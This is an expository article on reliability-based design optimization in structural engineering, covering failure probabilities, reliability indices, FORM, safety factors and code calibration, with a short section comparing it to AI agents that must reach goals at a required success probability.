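# Reliability-based design optimization in structural engineering as a precedent for success-constrained agents

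## Minimizing cost at a set probability of failure

Reliability-based design optimization (RBDO) is a method in structural engineering for choosing the cheapest or lightest design whose computed probability of failure is at or below a set limit. An engineer designing a roof does not know how much snow will fall on it or exactly how strong each beam will be. Adding material lowers the chance of collapse but never brings it to zero. Thoft-Christensen (2007) remarked in *Papers* that absolute safety would take infinite resources. Engineers therefore accept some chance of failure, and in RBDO they write that chance into the design problem as a number.

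Some proposals for AI agents of limited reach have the same mathematical form, in which the agent must achieve its goal with a required probability, using as little effort as possible. Structural engineers have studied such problems since about 1960, so their experience is evidence of what such a rule does in practice.

Engineers have designed few real structures with a full RBDO calculation. Dubourg, Sudret and Bourinet (2011), in *Reliability-based design optimization using kriging surrogates and subset simulation*, wrote that its use was still limited to academic examples, mostly because the calculations either rested on doubtful simplifications or took too much computing. According to Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, daily practice relies on design codes, in which committees have tuned the safety margins to some extent to reliability targets. Engineers also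 optimize structures for weight under code rules alone, with no explicit probabilities, and Lopez and Beck, in *Reliability-based design optimization strategies based on FORM*, warn that the optimum may then be less reliable. These groups need separate labels, because a finding about one may not hold for the others.

### Load, resistance and the limit state

Let S be the load on a structural member and R its resistance, the greatest load it can carry. Both are forces, here in kilonewtons (100 kN is roughly the weight of ten tonnes). The limit state is the boundary between acceptable and failed performance. Engineers describe it with a function g, in the simplest case

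g = R − S

The member holds while g is positive and fails when g is negative. The limit state is g = 0. Failure usually means collapse, but it can also mean becoming unfit for use, as when a floor sags too far. A real structure has many limit states, one for each way it can fail.

Since R and S are uncertain, g is uncertain too. The failure probability is the probability that g drops below zero within a stated period, and the period matters when comparing targets. In *TBA 4125*, a structural design course at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Köhler (2023) takes 1 in 100,000 per year as low enough. The standard target in the European code EN 1990, which Vrouwenvelder cites, corresponds to about 7 in 100,000 over fifty years. If the years are independent, Köhler's figure amounts to about 50 in 100,000 over the same period, roughly seven times the European value.

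Probabilities this small are awkward to handle, so engineers convert them into a reliability index, written beta. Suppose R and S are independent and each follows a normal distribution, with means μᵣ and μₛ and standard deviations σᵣ and σₛ. Then g is normal as well. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Beta is the number of standard deviations between the mean of g and zero:

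beta = (μᵣ − μₛ) / √(σᵣ² + σₛ²)

failure probability = Φ(−beta)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For other distributions, engineers compute the failure probability first and then find the corresponding beta. Duke University's course notes *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) include a conversion table that lists a beta of 2.33 for a failure probability of 1 in 100, 3.09 for 1 in 1,000 and 4.26 for 1 in 100,000. The EN 1990 target is a beta of 3.8. A beta that a code or client requires is a target reliability, and both it and the corresponding failure probability always apply to a reference period.

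### The optimization problem

Let d stand for everything the designer controls, such as thicknesses and diameters, and X for everything the designer does not control, such as loads and material strengths. Let c(d) be the cost or weight of the design. The RBDO problem is then:

minimize c(d)

subject to P(g(d, X) < 0) ≤ the target failure probability

Moustapha and Sudret (2019), in *Surrogate-assisted reliability-based design optimization*, set out a general version in which each failure mode has its own g and its own limit on the probability of failure, and the design must also satisfy ordinary constraints, such as bounds on the dimensions. They trace this formulation to Hilton and Feigen in 1960.

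Early work took a different approach, minimizing the construction cost plus the expected cost of failure, which is the cost of a collapse multiplied by its probability. The calculation then determines the failure probability, so nobody has to set it beforehand. Moustapha and Sudret report that this approach was of little practical use because engineers found it hard to put a money value on structural failure; it is now used mainly in studies of risk and life-cycle cost. A third approach fixes the budget and maximizes the structure's reliability.

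In the fixed-budget version, every gain in reliability improves the design, but in the version with a fixed failure probability, reliability beyond the target has no value. A design with half the permitted failure probability ranks no higher than one exactly at the limit, and it ranks lower if it weighs even a gram more. A constraint is called active when the best design meets it exactly.

### A steel rod in tension

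A steel rod with a load hanging from it is a simple example. The largest load in fifty years is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN. The rod's resistance is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. The designer chooses only the cross-sectional area. Weight and mean resistance are both proportional to that area, so the lightest acceptable rod is the one with the smallest mean resistance that meets the target probability of failure. A rod whose mean resistance equalled the mean load would have a 50% chance of breaking within fifty years.

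For a target of beta = 3.8, the condition on the mean resistance μᵣ is

(μᵣ − 100) / √((0.1 μᵣ)² + 20²) = 3.8

Squaring both sides gives

(μᵣ − 100)² = 14.44 × (0.01 μᵣ² + 400)

and collecting terms gives

0.8556 μᵣ² − 200 μᵣ + 4224 = 0

This equation has two solutions, 210.3 and 23.5. The lower one appears only because we squared the equation, and it corresponds to a rod far weaker than its load, with a beta of minus 3.8. The rod therefore needs a mean resistance of about 210 kN, or 2.1 times the mean load. To check this, the mean of g is 110 kN and its standard deviation is √(21² + 20²) = 29 kN, which gives a beta of 110/29 = 3.8.

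If the steel has a mean strength of 300 N/mm², the value Köhler uses in a similar example, the rod has a cross-section of about 700 mm². Its diameter is then 30 mm, and it weighs 5.5 kg per metre.

Lowering the target to beta = 3.0 leads, by the same steps, to 0.91 μᵣ² − 200 μᵣ + 6400 = 0 and a mean resistance of 181 kN, or 1.81 times the mean load. The rod is a little under 28 mm thick and weighs 4.7 kg per metre, a saving of 14%, but its failure probability rises from about 7 to about 135 in 100,000. The higher target therefore takes 16% more steel and makes failure about nineteen times less likely. That is a large gain in safety for little extra steel, though it depends on the assumed shape of the distributions far from their means, where measurements are scarce. Köhler notes that better distributions than the normal exist for snow load and timber strength, but uses the normal for simplicity.

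In both cases the constraint is active. A thinner rod would exceed the permitted failure probability and a thicker one would weigh more, so the lightest acceptable rod has exactly the permitted probability of failure.

### Safety factors and partial factors

A designer could arrive at the same 30 mm rod without using probability, by following the rule "make the mean resistance 2.1 times the mean load". This required ratio of resistance to the expected or specified load is called a safety factor. Each safety factor corresponds to exactly one beta as long as the relative scatter of load and resistance is fixed. If the standard deviation of the load rises from 20 kN to 30 kN, beta falls from 3.8 to 3.0 and failure becomes about eighteen times as likely, even though the factor is still 2.1.

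Modern codes deal with this by using partial factors, each applied to one load or one material. The procedure starts from cautious "characteristic" values. In Köhler's rod example, these are a strength that the steel has only a 5% chance of falling below and a load that has only a 2% chance of being exceeded. For the rod at beta = 3.8, they are 176 kN and 141 kN. The code writer then divides the required distance of 3.8 standard deviations between load and resistance according to how much each contributes to the total scatter. Both end up at a "design value" of 152 kN. The partial factor on resistance is therefore 176/152, or about 1.15, and the one on load is 152/141, or about 1.08. An engineer only has to divide the characteristic strength by 1.15, multiply the characteristic load by 1.08, and check that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load.

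For the same rod, the product of the two partial factors is about 1.25, while the factor on the means is 2.1. The rest of the margin comes from the cautious characteristic values, so a safety factor means little unless one knows which values it multiplies.

A code can't have separate factors for every structure, so in code calibration, code writers choose one set of partial factors that brings designs close to the target reliability. Köhler's course gives the example of a beam that carries its own weight and a point load, with a target beta of 4.2. As the span grows, more of the total load comes from self-weight, which is much less variable than the point load. He fitted the factors to a range of spans at once and added up the squared deviations from the target beta. The sum was 1.88 with a single safety factor and 0.026 with partial factors on the strength and on each load.

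### Natural variation and lack of knowledge

The rod calculation took the means and standard deviations as known, but in practice they are estimates. Engineers distinguish between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is natural variation, such as the change in snow load from one winter to the next, which remains however long anyone keeps records. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as doubt about the long-run average snow load at a site with ten years of measurements. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise.

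Uncertainty from random variation can become uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Before a rod is made, its strength varies with the output of the steelworks. Once the rod is in place, its strength is fixed but unknown. Thoft-Christensen points out that the computed failure probability stays the same but its meaning changes, because for the finished rod it depends partly on what the engineer knows and would change if the rod were tested.

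Imprecise knowledge of the parameters can make the calculated failure probability very uncertain. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) studied a case of the same form as the rod, with a mean resistance of 50 and a mean load of 20. With every parameter known, the failure probability was 0.0027. When they let both means and the standard deviation of the resistance vary by 10% either way, and the standard deviation of the load by 25%, the failure probability could lie anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.028, more than a five-hundredfold range. They judged this interval too wide for the analysis to be meaningful.

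Engineers who need a single figure usually treat both sorts of uncertainty alike and read the resulting probability as a degree of belief. Vrouwenvelder defends this approach because it lets them combine everything in one decision. The figure still covers only what somebody has put into the model, which usually omits design errors, bad workmanship and hazards that nobody thought of. A probability computed from the modeled uncertainties alone is called a nominal failure probability. Beck, Gomes and Bazan (2012) use the term for the inputs to their cost calculations in *On the Robustness of Structural Risk Optimization with Respect to Epistemic Uncertainties*.

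### The same problem for an agent

A success-constrained agent is an AI agent that minimizes effort or cost subject to reaching its goal with at least a required probability. Suppose it must deliver a parcel across a city by noon with a probability of at least 0.99. It discards every plan it rates below 0.99 and takes the remaining plan that uses the least money, energy or whatever else its designers count as effort. A success probability of at least 0.99 is a failure probability of at most 0.01, so this is the rod problem under different names, with a target beta of 2.33. The terms match as follows.

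| Structural design | Success-constrained agent |
|---|---|
| Design variables, such as the area of a rod | Plan or policy |
| Weight or cost | Effort, money or other resources |
| Limit state, g = 0 | Success criterion, the line between goal reached and goal missed |
| Failure probability | Probability of missing the goal |
| Target reliability | Required success probability |
| Reference period | Deadline |
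| Models of load and resistance | World model, the agent's account of how its actions lead to outcomes |
| Safety factor | Effort beyond what the expected case needs |
| Unmodeled failure mode | Way of missing the goal that the world model does not contain |

The two problems closely match mathematically, but safety comes from a different part of each. In structural design, the limit on failure probability protects people, and the pressure to save weight works against it. For a limited agent, a missed goal may be harmless (the parcel arrives at one o'clock). The probability constraint is there to make the agent useful, and minimizing effort is supposed to keep it from doing too much. An agent may also have to estimate the success of its own plans with the same world model that produced them, whereas a rod's failure probability is calculated by an engineer.

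### What engineers disagree about

Engineers have taken three positions on how a design should limit failure. The first is to set an explicit limit on the probability of failure, compute that probability for each candidate design, and have the optimization find the cheapest one that meets the limit. The second is to compute the reliability of structures that society already tolerates and require new ones to match it. The third is to keep safety factors regardless of the computed probabilities. Doorn and Hansson (2011) defend this position in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, arguing that some dangers have no meaningful probability, though they regard safety factors and probabilistic design as complementary. In practice, engineers mix these positions. For example, Duke University's notes include both a safety-factor constraint and a reliability constraint in the same RBDO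 problem.

Much of the dispute is about whether a computed failure probability predicts how often structures fall down or is only a score for ranking designs computed with the same models. If it is a prediction, engineers can choose a limit by weighing the probability of failure against money and lives. If it is only a score, matching accepted practice still makes sense, but an absolute limit can't be read as a failure rate. A related question is how close to the limit the optimizer brings a design. Old structures often had more strength than calculations required, and a method that trims each member to its target may remove the reserve that covered the model's omissions. Defenders of safety factors and defenders of explicit probabilities disagree most about how large that reserve should be and whether anyone can calculate it.

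## The case for designing to a failure probability

An engineer who chooses a safety factor of 1.5 accepts some chance of collapse without saying how large it is. Alfred Freudenthal argued in 1947 that engineers should derive safety factors from the statistics of loads and strengths. His *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure* (1956) set out procedures for calculating the factor from economic considerations and the expected variation in loads and materials. His *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, first printed in 1961, also accounted for length of service, because a structure that stands longer is exposed to more storms and is therefore more likely to fail. He thought designing for zero probability of failure was as unrealistic as designing for infinite life.

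By 1966 a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers had taken up the idea. Summarizing the committee's work, Freudenthal, Garrelts and Shinozuka treated load and strength as random variables and related the probability of failure to the conventional safety factor. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed a compromise in which the engineer states an allowable risk and adds an "uncertainty factor" for incomplete information. *Reliability Bases of Structural Safety and Design* (1974) concluded more firmly that, under uncertainty, engineers can assure safety only as a probability of survival.

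The practical argument for designing to a failure probability is that applying the same safety factor everywhere produces structures of very unequal safety. The preceding points do not prove that a computed probability is a good guide to design.

### One factor in two seas

In *Mooring System Reliability in Tropical Cyclone and North Sea Winter Storm Environments*, Stanisic, Efthymiou and colleagues (2019) studied the moorings of a large floating plant for liquefied natural gas. They modelled the same vessel in the North Sea and on the North West Shelf of Australia, using the same water depth and the same models of chain and soil strength. Winter storms produce the largest loads at the North Sea site, and tropical cyclones produce the largest loads at the Australian one.

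The international standard for moorings, ISO 19901-7, requires a chain to be able to carry at least 1.67 times its load in hundred-year conditions, which have a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in any year. Stanisic and colleagues calculated how safe a chain that just meets this rule is, and what safety factor it would need for an annual failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

| | North Sea | North West Shelf |
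|---|---|---|
| Annual failure probability with a factor of 1.67 | 0.2 in 10,000 | 6.8 in 10,000 |
| Load in 10,000-year conditions, relative to 100-year conditions | 1.34 | 1.95 |
| Factor needed for 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The same rule makes the Australian chain 34 times as likely to fail. For the piles that anchor the moorings to the seabed, where the standard's factor is 1.6, the ratio is 21.

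The difference comes from how fast the load grows as storms become rarer. In the North Sea, a storm that comes once in 10,000 years loads the chain only a third more than a hundred-year storm, well within the margin of 1.67. An Australian cyclone of the same rarity nearly doubles the load. When variation within each storm and errors in the load model are included, the 10,000-year load is 1.54 times the hundred-year design load in the North Sea and 2.15 times in Australia. These ratios are close to the required factors because chain strength varies little, so failure depends almost entirely on the load.

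Stanisic and colleagues also tried the seemingly simpler rule of designing directly for the 10,000-year storm, with no added factor. The annual failure probability was 2 in 10,000 for the Australian chain and 6.2 in 10,000 for the North Sea chain. Neither met the target, and the North Sea chain was now the less safe of the two because the rule ignores variation within a storm, which matters more there.

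These probabilities are computed from extrapolated rare loads, because nobody has 10,000 years of storm records. The study allowed for a modeling error in those loads with a standard deviation of 8%. A larger error would change the required factors but would hardly make them equal, since the steeper growth of cyclone loads is already visible in the wave heights and wind speeds.

Engineers could address this by using two safety factors instead of one. Stanisic and colleagues recommend revising the standards and express their result as factors, but they could find the values 1.5 and 2.1 only by calculating failure probabilities. The factor of 1.67 was not tied to any reliability target, and an engineer could not tell from the number alone that it suits one sea better than the other.

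### Putting steel where it buys the most safety

Giving every part the same failure probability can also waste material. Suppose a structure hangs from two steel rods like the one in the earlier example, one five times as long and therefore five times as heavy as the other, and fails if either rod does. Each rod has a mean resistance of 210 kN and a failure probability of 7.2 in 100,000, so the structure's failure probability is at most 14.5 in 100,000. Moving 1% of the long rod's steel to the short rod makes the short rod 5% stronger. The long rod's failure probability rises to 8.9 in 100,000 and the short rod's falls to 2.5, which lowers the limit for the structure by about a fifth, to 11.4, without adding weight.

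The general rule is to move material between parts until adding a kilogram to any of them would reduce the failure probability by the same amount. Light parts then have higher safety factors than heavy ones, because strengthening them takes less material. Acar and Haftka applied this reasoning to aircraft by moving material between the wing and the much lighter tail. Requiring the same safety factor for both would prevent this exchange.

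Designing to a failure probability also lets designers use less material when they have better information. If tighter quality control halved the scatter in the rod's strength, from 10% to 5% of the mean, a mean resistance of 184 kN would achieve the same beta of 3.8 with 13% less steel. With a fixed factor of 2.1 on the means, the rod would still need the same amount of steel. *Reliability-based structural design of a representative wing and tail system* (Acar, 2011) includes measures taken after the design stage, such as structural tests, in the optimization, so that a designer can weigh a test against extra metal.

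An airliner's safety factor is only part of what keeps it safe. Acar, Kale and Haftka estimated that the traditional factor of 1.5, taken alone, corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but crashes from structural failure are extremely rare. Conservative material values provide some of the remaining safety. A calculation that left out such measures could move material to the wrong place.

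### The first-order reliability method

Designing to a failure probability requires calculating small probabilities. In 1969 Allin Cornell proposed a shortcut that needs only the mean and standard deviation of g. It divides the mean by the standard deviation to get beta, which was 3.8 for the rod above.

The result depends on how the engineer writes g. For the rod, g = R/S − 1 describes the same failure as g = R − S. With the usual linear approximation around the mean values, the new g has a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which gives a beta of 2.3. The apparent failure probability rises from 7 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 100, although the rod is the same.

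Hasofer and Lind solved this problem in 1974 by defining beta as a distance to the boundary g = 0, which stays in the same place however one writes g. Their index is the basis of the first-order reliability method (FORM). Lopez and Beck describe the version that most RBDO programs use. For the rod, FORM works as follows.

1. Express each uncertain quantity in standard normal variables, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The resistance becomes R = 210.3 + 21.0 u₁ and the load becomes S = 100 + 20 u₂.
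2. Write the limit state in these variables: g = 110.3 + 21.0 u₁ − 20 u₂. The points where g = 0 form a straight line in the plane of u₁ and u₂.
3. Find the point on this line nearest to the origin. It is u₁ = −2.75, u₂ = 2.62.
4. Take its distance from the origin as beta: √(2.75² + 2.62²) = 3.8. The failure probability is Φ(−3.8), or about 7 in 100,000.

The nearest point is called the design point. Converted back to forces, it is a resistance of 210.3 − 57.9 = 152 kN and a load of 100 + 52.4 = 152 kN. The rod's partial factors were derived from these design values.

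In standard normal variables, probability density depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. The design point is therefore the most likely combination of load and strength at which the rod fails. A rod of average strength would break only under a load at least 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. A weak rod under a heavy load, each between 2.6 and 2.8 standard deviations from its mean, is far more likely. The coordinates also show that scatter in strength contributes 53% of beta squared and scatter in load 47%, so better information on either would help about equally.

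Loads and strengths are often not normally distributed. If they are independent, the engineer converts each one to a standard normal variable by matching probabilities. A load with a 2% chance of being exceeded becomes u = 2.05, because a standard normal variable has a 2% chance of exceeding 2.05. This conversion usually curves the boundary. FORM replaces the curved boundary with its tangent at the design point, which is why it is called "first-order".

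FORM is exact for the rod because the rod's boundary is straight. The approximation can be poor when the boundary is strongly curved or there is a second failure region. If a structure could fail in two opposite directions, each at a distance of 3.8, FORM would find only one of them and give a failure probability of 7 in 100,000, when the true figure is 14 in 100,000. Moustapha and Sudret regard these two situations as the main weakness of FORM-based RBDO methods.

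The alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random loads and strengths many times and counts the failures. It needs no tangent, but for a probability of 7 in 100,000 it takes about 1.4 million draws to reduce the standard error to 10% of the result. A computer can do this quickly for the rod, but when the stresses come from a finite element model, which divides a structure into thousands of small pieces, a single draw may take seconds or hours.

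### Searching for the lightest design

FORM gives the reliability of one design, but RBDO has to compare many. The direct approach nests two loops. The outer loop proposes a design, the inner loop runs FORM on it, and the outer loop uses the result to propose a better one. FORM's search for the nearest point is itself an optimization problem, so the computer has to solve one optimization problem at every step of another.

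The inner loop has two standard forms. The reliability index approach finds the nearest point on the failure boundary and compares its distance from the origin, beta, with the target. For a trial rod with a mean resistance of 200 kN, beta is 3.54, which is below the target of 3.8. The performance measure approach fixes the distance at 3.8 and finds the lowest value of g at that distance. For the same rod that value is −7.5 kN, so the rod is too weak by this measure too. The two approaches give the same result on whether a design is acceptable, but the second search can be easier because points at a fixed distance lie on a sphere, while the failure boundary may have an awkward shape or lie very far away. Lopez and Beck cite work in which the reliability index approach failed to converge for uniform and Gumbel variables. Engineers often use the Gumbel distribution for yearly maximum loads.

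Sequential optimization and reliability assessment (SORA) separates the loops. It finds the lightest design for fixed values of load and strength, runs one reliability analysis on that design, adjusts the fixed values and repeats. With load and strength fixed at their means, the lightest rod has a mean resistance of 100 kN. The reliability analysis at a distance of 3.8 gives a load of 168 kN and a strength 17 kN below the mean, so the next rod needs a mean resistance of 168 + 17 = 185 kN. Further rounds give 203.5, 208.4 and 209.8 kN, approaching the exact answer of 210.3 kN. The optimization in each round is an ordinary one without probabilities, for which efficient software exists.

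Single-loop methods drop the inner search. Some take the conditions that a nearest point must satisfy and add them to the design problem as constraints, so that the design and its design point converge together. Sequential approximate programming (SAP) uses a formula to update its estimate of the point at each step. Lopez and Beck compared the performance-measure version of SAP with the other methods on three problems. The table gives the average reduction in computation relative to the double loop with the reliability index approach.

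| Problem | Performance measure approach | SORA | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical test problem with three limit states | 20% | 42% | 77% |
| Short column | 43% | 66% | 86% |
| Steel plate, finite element model | 67% | 56% | 88% |

In one version of the plate problem, the double loop needed 816 finite element calculations and about 3 hours 20 minutes. SAP needed 96 calculations and 27 minutes.

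The percentages depend partly on how each method was programmed. On the mathematical test problem, Lopez and Beck's version of the reliability index approach used 1.71 times as many evaluations as published versions, while their SAP program used fewer than its published counterpart. The comparison also mainly measures speed. All four methods use FORM, so however fast they are, they share its error in the failure probability when the boundary is curved.

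Faster methods can also be less robust. Moustapha and Sudret report a benchmark in which several single-loop methods often failed to converge when they started far from the best design. These methods also had trouble with the high reliability targets that matter for buildings and bridges. Lopez and Beck describe an exhaust-system problem with 144 constraints in which different methods and starting points led to different final designs, because the optimizers stopped at local optima.

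More recent methods return to simulation but reduce the computation it requires. According to Moustapha and Sudret, a double loop with plain Monte Carlo simulation takes 100 million to a billion evaluations of g, and advanced sampling reduces this to between 10,000 and 100,000. That is still too many for a slow model, so engineers fit a surrogate, a fast approximation based on a limited number of runs of the full model, and run the simulation on the surrogate. Adaptive versions choose each new run of the full model where it will improve the surrogate most.

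Engineers have tried RBDO on parts of real aircraft in studies of what the method could offer. *System reliability optimization of aircraft wings* (1989) compared two wing designs for a light commuter plane, one made to US aviation rules and the other by reliability optimization. *Probabilistic Analysis and Design of a Raked Wing Tip*, by Mason, Chen and colleagues at NASA, applied RBDO to a wing tip for the Boeing 767, using a finite element model with eight critical load cases.

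### A limit for each member or for the whole structure

An engineer who sets a failure probability has to say whether it applies to each part or to the whole structure. Suppose a roof hangs from ten rods, each with a failure probability of 7.2 in 100,000, and falls if any one of them breaks. If the rods fail independently, the roof's failure probability is about 72 in 100,000, which corresponds to a beta of 3.2, compared with 3.8 for a single rod. If the rods always fail together, the roof's failure probability is the same as a single rod's. The true figure usually lies between these two, since the rods share the same snow but differ in strength. Likewise, an agent that must complete ten independent steps, each with a success probability of 0.99, reaches its goal only about 90% of the time.

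Redundancy has the opposite effect. If the roof can stay up after losing a rod, a strict limit on every member may waste steel. To calculate the failure probability of the whole structure, engineers list the combinations of member failures that would bring it down, known as cut sets. A cut set occurs when all its members fail, and the structure fails when any cut set occurs. The value of g for a cut set is therefore the largest g among its members, and the value for the structure is the smallest among its cut sets.

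This is the probability that people under the roof care about, so a limit on the whole structure fits the argument for explicit probabilities better than a limit on each member. Engineers often set separate limits anyway because the combined problem is hard to compute. Taking the largest and smallest of many functions produces a boundary with many corners, which FORM's single tangent approximates poorly. Simulation can handle the corners, but it counts each random draw as either a failure or a success. Making a rod slightly thicker usually leaves that count unchanged, so the optimizer gets no information about whether the change helped.

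### Counting how badly a structure fails

The buffered failure probability avoids this difficulty. An engineer can calculate it from a simulation by sorting the outcomes from the most negative g upward, then adding them to a group in that order until the group's average g rises to zero. The buffered failure probability is the share of all outcomes in this group, which contains every failure and enough near-failures to offset them.

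For the rod, the ordinary failure probability is 7 in 100,000 and the buffered one is about 19 in 100,000. The buffer consists of cases in which the rod holds with less than about 7 kN to spare. If the failures were more severe, bringing the average margin up to zero would take more near-failures, and the buffered probability would be higher.

*Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues, 2021) argues for using the buffered failure probability in place of the ordinary one. The ordinary failure probability counts a load 0.01 kN above the allowable strength the same as a load 100 kN above it, and ignores loads just below it. It can also jump when the definition of failure changes slightly. In the paper's example, a quantity equals −1 with probability 0.8, 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.1, and failure means exceeding a threshold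 of 0. Moving the threshold to just below 0 doubles the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2, while the buffered probability stays near 0.3. This stability is useful because thresholds are often matters of judgment.

Their other reason is that if the cost and the limit state are convex functions of the design, the buffered problem is convex too, so any design the optimizer can't improve by small changes is the best one overall. The ordinary failure probability does not preserve convexity. Chaudhuri and colleagues showed the advantage on a short column with uncertain force, bending and material strength. They made the problem convex by working with the logarithms of the column's width and depth, and could then guarantee the best design for the random sample they had drawn.

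Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted cross-section against failure probability and found nearly the same curve for ordinary RBDO and the buffered method. When both methods used the same number as their limit, the buffered method produced a thicker column, but ordinary RBDO with a stricter limit would do the same. In this example, the benefit of the buffered method was its guarantee, since it needed about as much steel as ordinary RBDO for a given level of safety.

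The buffered failure probability makes possible calculations for whole structures that engineers used to avoid. *S-BORM* (Byun, de Oliveira and Royset, 2022) optimized a ten-member truss with 108 failure modes, limiting the buffered failure probability of the entire truss to 1 in 1,000. The calculation took 14 seconds with about 400,000 random samples. The resulting truss had an ordinary failure probability of 0.37 in 1,000, so the buffer made the limit about 2.7 times as strict. In a simpler example, a beam held up by a bar, the limit was 3.7 times as strict. A target chosen for ordinary failure probabilities therefore can't simply be reused for buffered ones.

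The guarantee of finding the best design doesn't extend to these systems, because their limit states are not convex. Byun and colleagues ran the truss problem from 100 starting points, and only 46 led to a design within 3% of the cheapest they found. For an electrical substation with 12 components, 7 did. They advise trying many starting points, which their method is fast enough to allow.

The buffered probability also has drawbacks. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the averages it relies on are harder to estimate when extreme outcomes are rare but very large, because a few samples can dominate the result. It also brings back the ambiguity that Hasofer and Lind removed. The ordinary failure probability is the same whether g is written as R − S or R/S − 1, but the buffered one changes, since it depends on the size of g as well as its sign. The size of g does not always measure harm. A flood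 wall overtopped by a meter of water does more damage than one overtopped by a centimeter, but a rod that breaks drops its load whether the overload was slight or large.

### Designing from data instead of distributions

All these methods depend heavily on the probability distributions an engineer assumes for the loads and strengths. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov, 2025) treats this as an important drawback of RBDO and proposes using measurements directly. Each measured combination of conditions becomes a scenario, and the optimizer looks for the cheapest design that meets the requirements in every scenario.

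A design made this way could fit the recorded cases but fail in slightly different ones. To guard against this, Crespo and colleagues surround each scenario with perturbed versions, spread according to how inaccurate the measurements might be. The designer can also let the optimizer drop a chosen number of scenarios, which lowers the cost and raises the risk. Choosing that number serves much the same purpose as the constraint on failure probability, which no longer appears in the problem.

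They tested the method on an aircraft wing that bends and twists in the airflow. A wing designed from only 50 scenarios had no failures in 10,000 simulated cases. That is a good result for so little data, but it only shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3 in 10,000. The target in EN 1990 is roughly four times as strict, and supporting it at the same confidence would take more than 40,000 trials without a failure.

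## The case for setting targets from accepted practice

Someone has to choose the failure probability that an engineer designs to. Code committees have mostly based it on existing buildings, so that structures built under a new code are about as reliable as those people already use without complaint.

The main argument for setting targets from accepted practice is that a computed failure probability is partly a convention. Someone has to choose the shape of each distribution, estimate the standard deviations and decide which errors to leave out. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, calls it a misconception to treat failure probability as a property of the structure rather than of the analysis.

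Suppose two committees study the steel rod from the earlier example, with a mean resistance of 210 kN and a mean load of 100 kN. One assumes a standard deviation of 20 kN for the load and computes a beta of 3.8, while the other assumes 30 kN and computes 3.0. If the law requires a beta of 3.8, the first committee keeps the rod and the second asks for a mean resistance of 248 kN, which takes 18% more steel. If both instead set their targets to match the rods already in use, both arrive at 210 kN. The second committee uses its pessimistic model both to set the target and to check the new design, so the pessimism cancels out.

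Some computed values are also hard to believe as predictions. In *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (US National Bureau of Standards, 1980), Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell calculated a beta of 7.4 for a typical brick wall built under inspection. Taken literally, that value means about 7 such walls in 100 trillion would fail. It is still useful for comparing walls, since the same wall built without inspection has a beta of 4.7.

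### Backward calibration

Deriving a target from existing designs is sometimes called backward calibration. It has four steps.

1. Choose a set of design situations and weight each by how common it is.
2. Design a member for each situation under the old code and compute its beta.
3. Take the weighted average of these betas as the target.
4. Choose the partial factors for the new code that bring its designs closest to the target, usually by minimizing the weighted sum of squared deviations.

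If wₖ is the weight of situation k and βₖ is its beta under the new factors, the quantity to minimize is

Σ wₖ (βₖ − β_target)²

For example, two rods might each carry a mean load of 100 kN. One supports a heavy roof, with 80 kN of permanent weight and 20 kN of snow, and the other a light roof, with 20 kN of permanent weight and 80 kN of snow. The standard deviation is 5% of the mean for permanent weight, 20% for snow and 10% for the strength of the rods. The old code requires a mean resistance of 1.9 times the total mean load, or 190 kN for each rod. Because snow varies more than permanent weight, the rod under the light roof is less reliable. If both rods count equally, the target is the average of their betas, 4.08. Factors of 1.65 on permanent weight and 2.17 on snow give both rods this beta.

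| | Heavy roof | Light roof |
|---|---|---|
| Mean resistance, old code | 190 kN | 190 kN |
| Beta, old code | 4.54 | 3.62 |
| Mean resistance, new code | 175 kN | 207 kN |
| Beta, new code | 4.08 | 4.08 |

The rods together need about 0.5% more steel than before, and their combined failure probability falls from 15 to 4.5 in 100,000. The fit is exact because there are two factors for two rods, but a real code has a handful of factors for thousands of situations, so some scatter always remains.

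A committee can average the failure probabilities instead of the betas. For the two rods, the average probability is 7.5 in 100,000, which corresponds to a beta of 3.79. Designing both rods to that value would keep the expected number of failures unchanged and save nearly 5% of the steel. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, accepts either average as long as the committee uses the same one throughout, and expects the results to differ only marginally. The results differ more for the two rods because the new factors completely remove a large difference in reliability.

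### From a design point to a partial factor

When separate committees set the factors for load and material, each needs a way to calculate its own. They start from the design point. For the rod with a beta of 3.8, the strength at that point was 2.75 standard deviations below the mean. Dividing 2.75 by 3.8 gives 0.72, the sensitivity factor of the strength. This sensitivity factor differs between structures, but European codes fix it at 0.8 for resistance so that the material committee can work without knowing the load.

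Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, describe the calculation in the 2023 edition of the European concrete code, EN 1992-1-1:

partial factor = exp(0.8 × beta × V) / bias

V is the standard deviation of the resistance divided by its mean. The exponential is approximately the ratio of the mean resistance to the resistance at the design point. The bias is the ratio of the mean resistance to the value the design formula gives, so dividing by it gives the engineer credit for a cautious formula.

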